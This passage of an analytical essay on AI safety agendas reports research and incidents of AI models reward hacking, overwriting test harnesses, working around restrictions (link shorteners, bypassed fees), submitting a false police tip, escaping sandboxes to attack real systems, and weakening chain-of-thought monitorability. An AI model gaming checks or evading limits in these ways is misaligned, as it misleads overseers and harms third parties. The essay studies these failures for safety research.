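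| Measurement | Developers don't know what a system could do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of safety training | Broad skills remain after the safeguards have gone | Only if laboratories release general agents | Only if laboratories release general agents, until text models catch up | Yes |
| Moral status | A system may have interests of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Learned goals, misuse, measurement and moral status would matter even if deep reinforcement learning had stayed dominant. The rise of language models therefore doesn't excuse these four omissions as a whole, although parts of them do depend on it, such as the omission of assistants that explain an attack in plain English.

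Whether omitting the removal of safety training counts as a paradigm gap depends on the kind of AI an author expected. Such removal matters because developers train a network broadly and adjust it afterwards. That practice could have arisen from training on video as well as text, and researchers were already adapting image networks this way by 2014. The omission is a paradigm gap if the author expected agents trained from scratch on their own tasks, but it is harder to excuse if the author expected developers to reuse general networks.

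All three histories come from someone who knows what actually happened, so the table deserves only limited trust. The entries for learned goals have the best support, because experimenters have watched RL agents make the mistake. The conditional answers about released agents have the weakest support, because they depend on decisions by laboratories that never existed.

### Reward hacking returns

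The return of RL also offers a way to check the problems that the agendas did list. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their five problems "only make sense in the context of RL" and that others become more complex with it. If so, the problems should have been mild while models were trained mainly by text prediction, and worsened when RL returned.

Reward hacking was mild during the several years when developers used RL mainly to fine-tune language models on human ratings, but it never went away. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which such models produced text that scored very highly on a learned measure of people's preferences but that people rated badly. They also describe a simulated claw from 2017 that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to its human raters as if it were holding the ball.

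Since late 2024, developers have used much more RL to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, describes a task that asked OpenAI's o3 to make a calculation run as fast as possible. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and switched off a step needed to measure the real running time.

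The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's attempts at HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it every time. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may also have given it the idea. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated like this.

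METR also ran one task 20 times with each of several extra instructions. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Neither did presenting the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives METR's cheating rates for two other prompts as 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 attempts per prompt, the difference is only three attempts and could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the request made cheating more common.

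Reward hacking can also be merely odd. According to MIRI, OpenAI trained a model with a reward that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model began mentioning them more often, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on its answers, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

None of this shows that RL was the cause, because models changed in many other ways between 2020 and 2025. A better test compares the same model before and after RL. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this with four pairs of open-weight models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They tested each model in eight situations where it could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a sales assistant cannot meet its quota honestly on the last day of the quarter, but it can record invalid sales. In another, the file describing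 one of several tasks is empty, and the grading software checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they tested separately, made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

In all four pairs, the model cheated more often after RL, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose starting model had already learned from the answers of RL-trained models, and the next smallest was 56%. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the programming situations but by only 43% in the others. This is the pattern one would expect if RL was responsible, because the models had done much of their RL on programming and mathematics.

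Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination, because before RL some of the models were too weak to get far enough in the harder situations to cheat. Unlike METR, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a model cheated much less often, though it did not stop, when they told it not to exploit a particular flaw or let it give up on a task. The two findings may differ because of how specific the instructions were.

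### Who checks the rewards?

In 2021, critics of language models could have called reward hacking obsolete more easily than any of the other four problems. It has since returned. So has scalable oversight, another of the five, because developers now need enormous numbers of training tasks, each with its own reward, and people cannot check them all. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the difficulties that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had with this.

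In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its programs, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. Automated monitors had flagged some of these environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

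In 2016 Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot whose supervisors don't have time to check what it does with every phone and candy wrapper. Anthropic's reviewers were checking rewards rather than decisions, but they also ran short of time.

### Does cheating lead to worse?

*Concrete Problems* treated reward hacking as a failure at a particular task, such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Recent experiments test whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes dangerous in other ways. If it does, reward hacking is a more serious problem than the 2016 paper suggested.

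In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved in other ways. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the Anthropic team first trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then used RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked. The resulting model cheated, sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. This other misbehavior stopped when the team prevented the cheating, gave the model varied safety training, or used a prompt during training that presented the cheating as acceptable.

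Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but only some showed wider misbehaviour. Even at its highest, the rate of wider misbehaviour was about 4% to 12%, and it varied a lot between runs.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the invented documents and let two open models discover the cheats through RL. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120b, often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. It also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which worked even on tasks designed to have no common weakness. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores stayed close to zero on the six tests of wider misbehaviour from the Anthropic study. Yudelson and Ivanov tried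 telling a model during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobedience would corrupt it further, but this changed nothing. They acknowledge that they may not have trained the models for long enough, and nearly all their tasks involved software.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic, with results somewhere between these. The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet when a test had no obvious grader or score, the cheating model behaved well, and the researchers found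 no sign that it had the goal of preserving itself or sabotaging research.

In all the studies, a model that learns to cheat on some tasks also cheats on others that offer a score. The results differ when there is no score to gain. The invented documents are a plausible reason, since among the studies that Yudelson and Ivanov compare closely with their own, only those by MacDiarmid's team and the institute used them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and to connect it with a malicious character.

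In the imagined RL world, a game-trained agent that has never read a story has no concept of a malicious character to adopt. It would probably still cheat, and it might do great damage in pursuit of a score, as Qi and colleagues' model did in simulation. But if cheating spreads to general malice at all, it may do so only in models trained on text.

### Side effects on real websites

The 2016 robot that knocks over a vase on its way across the room has close relatives on the internet. On 9 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described cases in which Claude models had:

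- exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- got around a fee or an access token to reach data;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Most of these were cases of what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the definition, which is that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. An agent that takes data without paying because the fee is in the way behaves much like the robot with the vase.

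A program had sent the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to randomly chosen web pages, where it was supposed to think up example tasks and perform them. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the Philadelphia police's form for tips from the public. It wrote that it remembered somebody "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the message as spam and never passed it on to investigators.

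The instructions were meant to prevent accidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Amodei and colleagues had described this difficulty. A designer can penalise breaking a vase, they wrote, but there are too many kinds of "vase" to list.

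"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered more general remedies and explained why each would be hard to get right. Penalizing any difference from the starting state would make a robot resist changes made by other people. It might be better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. A third remedy was to limit an agent's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for almost nothing, as does the submit button on a police form, because each can only be pressed or not pressed.

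Anthropic's immediate response was simpler than any of these. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. The 2016 paper was therefore right about the problem, but its proposed remedies have not yet been shown to work in this setting.

It is hard to tell how common such accidents are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. The company did publish figures for more serious incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found four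 cases in which a model had broken into real systems.

All four took place in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system, and the targets were real. This resembles distributional shift, as when a robot trained in an office behaves the same way on a factory floor. Claude had been assigned to attack simulated computers, and it was a crime to do the same to a stranger's real computer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic suspects that Claude saw evidence of the real internet and explained it away.

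Accidents were far more frequent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), though it had been asked to hack and its usual safeguards were switched off.

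Safe exploration has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, so it evidently considered accidents during training possible. But it found no serious case in the RL training transcripts among the 481 million it searched.

### What RL explains and what it doesn't

Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* have thus appeared in leading systems of a kind that the paper did not predict. This is good evidence that the list did not just reflect the deep reinforcement learning of its time. *Concrete Problems* predicted that similar issues would arise in other kinds of AI, and it was right about these four.

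It is weaker evidence about RL itself. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named three trends that would make accidents more likely: the promise of RL, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. All three have advanced together since 2024. Models now work for hours with a browser and a command line, and even a model without any RL training might fill in the wrong form if given a browser. Anthropic suspects that flawed rewards contributed to the summer's break-ins but says they were not the only cause. The four pairs of models separate RL's effect on reward hacking from the effects of the other trends reasonably well, but nobody has made a comparable test for side effects.

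These agents also still begin as text predictors, which changes the nature of the old problems. METR contrasts o3 with a program from 2016 that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That program did not know what a race was, so it could not have known that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast calculation was in line with the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. A natural remedy in 2016 was to describe the goal better, but that is not enough for a model that can already state the goal correctly and ignores it.

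The return of RL tests only some of the table's answers about the six omissions. It supports the answer on measurement. OpenAI found that o3 and its successors reasoned more about their own situation as RL for general abilities went on, and such awareness has already distorted safety test results. So heavy use of RL seems to make measurement harder, at least in models that can read and write.

The return of RL is weaker evidence about learned goals. Qi and colleagues' model learned to pursue reward from tasks that rewarded cheating, whereas the omitted problem concerns agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The game with the keys and boxes remains better evidence for that problem. The return of RL also cannot show what would have happened with misuse, moral status or the removal of safety training without language models, because every system involved is a language model.

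## What present agendas assume and may be missing

Applying the five-step procedure to the safety agendas of 2025 and 2026 now has an advantage over the critique that somebody will probably publish in ten years, because nobody yet knows which omissions will turn out to matter. The cut-off date for deciding what a revised agenda should contain is today, 5 December 2026, but whether the authors overlooked something they should have seen still depends on what was accessible when each agenda came out.

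### What today's authors leave out

Google DeepMind has published the agenda with the clearest boundaries. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how the company plans to prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), in their case a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four kinds of risk:

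- misuse, in which a user has the AI do harm against the developer's wishes;
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend;
- mistakes, in which the AI does harm without realising it;
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems when no single one of them is at fault.

Shah and colleagues' agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones very unlikely, and structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer would struggle to create alone. They postpone work on the dangers of superintelligence, of systems that edit their own networks, and of goals that drift as a deployed system keeps learning. They also set aside research that would take many years to pay off, including agent foundations, the kind of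 theory MIRI proposed in 2014.

Nearly all these exclusions are named and explained, which is more than most of the earlier authors did. But the definitions do not cover the head of an AI company using its system to seize power. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, because both require harm that the developer does not want. The system has made no mistake, and the harm is not structural, because it would disappear if one person behaved differently. Shah and colleagues say only in general terms that their four areas are not exhaustive, whereas Soares and Fallenstein named this problem in their 2014 agenda.

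Other agendas have looser boundaries. For its 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important, then sorted the answers. Anthropic says the result is not comprehensive. In May, Anthropic (2026) added a separate agenda covering systems already in use, AI that does AI research, and AI's effects on the economy and security.

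The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on systems that pursue a harmful course of their own, outside human control. AISI says that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond AGI. For *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which accompanies a research fund of over £15 million, AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the field underrates. It concedes that many of the agenda's questions concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and refers readers to lists from DeepMind, Anthropic and others for ideas.

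The broadest agenda comes from two meetings in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed the first, and Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) revised it after the second as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Both versions cover technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The revision adds a part on how society can withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gives more weight to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Research on the removal of safety training is therefore now a priority, although none of the four early agendas set it as a research problem.

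This agreement between agendas is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because lists built from earlier lists can repeat their omissions. The 2025 Singapore document draws on an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of evidence, and on other lists, including those of DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote FLI's priorities in 2015, sat on the steering committee for the 2026 revision.

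### DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues also state what they assume about the future of AI, and what follows from each assumption:

- Developers will keep building AI in roughly the present way, so safeguards should suit present methods.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, so people will need AI to help them supervise AI.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030, so developers need safeguards they can add at short notice.
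- AI may speed up AI research, so safety researchers may have to hand more of their own work to AI.
- Abilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing and research effort grow gradually, so researchers can postpone dangers that are not yet in sight.

Shah and colleagues defend the first assumption at length. They argue that past progress came from more computing, more data and better algorithms, and that all three can plausibly keep growing or improving at about the same rate until 2030. Present methods also have far more money and trained staff behind them than any rival. The paper then considers how the assumption could be wrong. If present methods stopped producing progress, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a different kind of AI took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to "fundamentally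 reconsider" their approach.

This is candid, but the assumption is so broad that it gives little warning. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up computing and data, using learning and search, and making algorithms more efficient, and they give large language models and AlphaGo as examples. By that definition, the paradigm did not change between 2016 and 2020. Amodei and colleagues could have made the same assumption in 2016 and been right, but still have prepared for reward-seeking agents when text predictors were coming. The two alternatives that Shah and colleagues mention, systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of people, are much more exotic than the change that surprised researchers.

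The assumption about sudden jumps has a different weakness, because steady growth in ability can produce sudden growth in harm. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its attacks (0.9²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. Casper and colleagues report that new models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The assumption could still be true, since it concerns ability and not its effects, but agenda writers need time to prepare for the effects.

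### Reading a model's reasoning

One of the most useful safeguards of 2025 is a second program that reads a reasoning model's "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. This depends on the model writing out its thoughts as text before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for AI safety but warn that it may be fragile. Ten of these researchers also co-wrote DeepMind's agenda.

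Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which information passes upwards through a stack of layers. A result from a high layer cannot get back to a lower one unless the model writes it down and then reads it, so any long enough calculation has to pass through the text. For example, a network with 100 layers might manage at most 100 sequential steps of reasoning before it has to write something. A problem that takes 1,000 such steps would need ten passes, with at least nine notes in between. If the network ran through its layers twice on each pass, four notes would be enough, and with ten times it would need none.

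Models also tend to think out loud when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less reliable than the need for notes, since a model might lose it in training or learn that somebody is reading. They describe four developments that could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading:

- much more RL that rewards only the final answer, which gives a model no reason to keep its notes in plain English;
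- training on the notes themselves, for instance to make them shorter or less offensive;
- indirect pressure, as when developers reward answers for looking good and the same network writes both answers and notes;
- new architectures that can reason at length without writing anything.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still gave reassuring news. It reported that leading models had shown little ability in tests to control what they write in their notes, which should make it harder for them to hide anything there. Then in September, a news report claimed that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "recurrent depth", as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* This technique runs information through the same layers repeatedly, like the network in the example that needs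 fewer notes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

AI systems are nevertheless clearly becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of Astra, which mentions "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI researchers write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) that they expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. They found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, so monitoring written reasoning may become a weaker safeguard even if nobody changes the architecture. UK AISI's *How AI systems are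 becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

Korbak and colleagues described this danger 14 months before Astra, so it can't fairly be called their blind spot. It is a problem for anyone who relied on their safeguard without preparing a replacement. It also affects DeepMind's list of exclusions. Shah and colleagues postponed the danger of drifting goals partly because present architectures cannot do much step-by-step reasoning internally, and they thought that might not change without "significant architectural innovation". Recurrent depth is an innovation of that type, though perhaps only a small one so far, so their reason is worth re-examining.

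### Researchers who expect a different kind of AI

Some prominent researchers think language models will not lead to the most capable AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predict that AI will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from what happens when it acts. They expect experience to "ultimately dwarf" today's human data (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself (reported in Physics World).

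Yann LeCun now argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He wants machines that learn, largely from video, to predict how the world behaves, and then plan actions to meet objectives their designers set. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, presents a third view in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects somebody to discover a learning method similar to the brain's. AI built with it would need far less computing than today's models and could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. It would learn from reward instead of imitating people, and Byrnes thinks it would be ruthless by default.

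Each of these forecasts, if correct, would affect present safeguards differently. Korbak and colleagues think models write readable notes because they first learned from human text, so an agent that learned mostly from experience might have no reason to use English. LeCun's machines would bring back the 2014–2016 question of how to specify an objective properly. If Byrnes is right, Shah and colleagues will not get the gradual warning they rely on. Limiting what a system can access and testing what it can do should be useful in all three cases.

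The best reply to the dissenters is that agents built on language models keep getting better. By October 2026 these agents had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so anyone who expected them to stall before doing original work was wrong.

But a defender of deep RL could have given the same reply in 2016, when RL was beating one game after another. Continued success shows that a method has not reached its limit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a better one is coming. The current success also doesn't clearly refute Silver and Sutton, since today's models are trained heavily with RL, which is a kind of learning from experience. A reasonable author would probably still spend most of an agenda on language-model agents. It is also worth spending a week going through the list and asking what a different kind of AI would change, a check that would have been useful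 in 2016.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Most tests of AI systems examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads within such teams. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. They had instructions not to tailor a program to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

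Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' programs. The system labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them how acceptance worked. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

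Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record and 82% did if it was labelled as accepted.

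The habit could also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on another problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

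The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar outside these experiments, in a DeepMind project. An agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

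The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents in another case probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat.

DeepMind's agenda appears to cover this problem, although Shah and colleagues leave structural risks, which arise among many systems, to others. They define a risk as structural only if changing one system's alignment would not have prevented it. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted in the same situation, which suggests that better training of each model could prevent much of the spread. If so, the problem belongs under misalignment, which the agenda covers, but developers could miss it by testing agents separately. Shah and colleagues could not have known these results in April 2025. Casper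 and colleagues already recommend adversarial tests of agents working together, and a revision today could add Vaid's suggestion that agents should see one another's graded work during tests.

### Six candidate gaps

People have already described enough possible gaps in print to try applying the three verdicts. The verdicts are provisional because any of these dangers may never occur.

| Candidate gap | Closest statement in an agenda | Provisional verdict |
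|---|---|---|
| Cheating that spreads among agents | Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks | Partly a declared exclusion, and the 2026 Singapore revision addresses it |
| Safety without readable reasoning | Korbak and colleagues warn that readable reasoning may not last | Paradigm gap, declared in advance |
| Goals that drift as a system keeps learning | Shah and colleagues postpone it | Declared exclusion, with a reason that has weakened |
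| Systems that learn mainly from experience or video | Shah and colleagues would reconsider their approach if the paradigm changed | Paradigm gap |
| Harm that the developer intends | None of DeepMind's four definitions fits it | Possible foreseeable blind spot |
| Moral status of AI systems | DeepMind's agenda and the 2026 Singapore revision have no section on it | Possible foreseeable blind spot |

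The last two rows need the most attention because authors can fix them without waiting for a new kind of AI. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in late 2024, several months before DeepMind's agenda. In the agenda, Shah and colleagues consider only harm to humanity, which excludes harm to AI systems without naming it.

A foreseeable blind spot must also be worth more than the weakest item on the list, and it is uncertain whether the moral status of AI systems meets that test. The number of systems could make the harm enormous, but useful experiments are still hard to find. Harm that the developer intends looks like a stronger candidate. Researchers could try to detect whether somebody has secretly trained a model to serve one person, using methods they are already developing to find other hidden goals. An AI company may be badly placed to write about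 its own executives, but its researchers could say so and name the subject as one they are leaving to others.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Authors who postpone work on a danger assume there will be time to return to it. Errors in recent forecasts suggest that they should allow themselves less time than feels natural. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

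Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Expert forecasts were least accurate about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

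Others have found smaller errors, or errors in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, although forecasters underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

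So experts' recent forecasts have been too slow, more so for AI's capabilities than for its economic effects. The error about capabilities matters more for an agenda. If Shah and colleagues had planned to return to superintelligence when AI began to solve problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and had used the 2024 survey to predict when that would happen, they would have been about 28 years late. But in all these cases the forecasters were told what to forecast, and someone can predict a test score accurately and still fail to think of a danger that an agenda should include.

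### Looking for gaps in advance

Some agendas already include ways of finding their own gaps. UK AISI's alignment team sketches "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. Shah and colleagues want red teams to try to break a plan by showing that one of its assumptions is false. In their section on misuse, they recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to avoid "shared blind spots". Both methods test an argument that somebody has already written, so they are better at finding a weak step in it than a topic it leaves out.

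Another method, which managers call a premortem, is to imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. It grew out of *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people give more reasons for an event, and more specific ones, when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as merely possible. Placing the event in the past instead of the future made little difference in itself. The researchers counted reasons but did not test whether they were correct, although management writers often cite the paper as showing that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes.

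In a later test, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who simply criticised it. This effect is useful for authors who are too sure of their agenda, but it is not evidence that they will find the right gap. The method uses the same habit that causes hindsight bias, which is that people easily explain an outcome they already know. Because the outcome here is imaginary, the explanations are only suggestions to check.

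Horizon scanning draws on more people. In conservation science, William Sutherland and colleagues have run a yearly scan since 2009 in which experts propose little-known issues, score them privately, discuss them and score them again. When the organisers reviewed their first 15 issues ten years later, they judged that five, including microplastic pollution, had gone on to have widespread effects, and that three had not emerged. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't cover important issues that the experts never proposed.

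Two separate groups can estimate how many issues they have missed, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals and software engineers have borrowed for counting bugs. If one group lists *a* risks, the other lists *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose two groups list 30 and 20 risks and share 15. The estimated total is 40, and they have found 35 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate is reliable only if the groups work independently. If they read each other's papers first and therefore share 18 risks, the estimated total falls to about 33, of which they have found 32. The lists then look nearly complete only because the groups copied from each other. Today's agendas share so many authors and sources that counting their common topics would be misleading in the same way.

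The cheapest improvement would be a dated public list of what an agenda excludes. An entry based on DeepMind's agenda might read:

- Excluded: goals that drift as a system keeps learning in use.
- Reason: present models cannot reason far without writing their thoughts down.
- Reopen if: a leading developer releases a model that reasons much further internally.
- Next review: in six months.

Astra might have triggered such a review in September 2026. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) comes close to this practice. It says that its plan works only if leading AI systems "keep looking like LLMs" (large language models) with reasoning that people can monitor, and it links to prediction markets on its assumptions. Authors could abuse such a list by excluding hundreds of things to protect themselves from blame. They would gain less from this if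 they had to give each item a probability that others could score later.

AI may soon make these probabilities easy to obtain. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. It is still unclear whether they do as well on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Agenda writers would mostly need answers to these, such as how likely a safeguard is to fail if the next leading model is not a transformer.

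### Dangers nobody has thought of

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the danger. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a poor record at a similar task, thinking of alternatives to their theories. They often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of, which is safe only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford shows that past scientists repeatedly missed theories that the evidence of their time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. There is little reason to believe that today's scientists are different, so their best theories may also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

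One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles, which then form the same part in the child. By Stanford's account, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, so a more careful comparison of the explanations he did consider could not have helped him.

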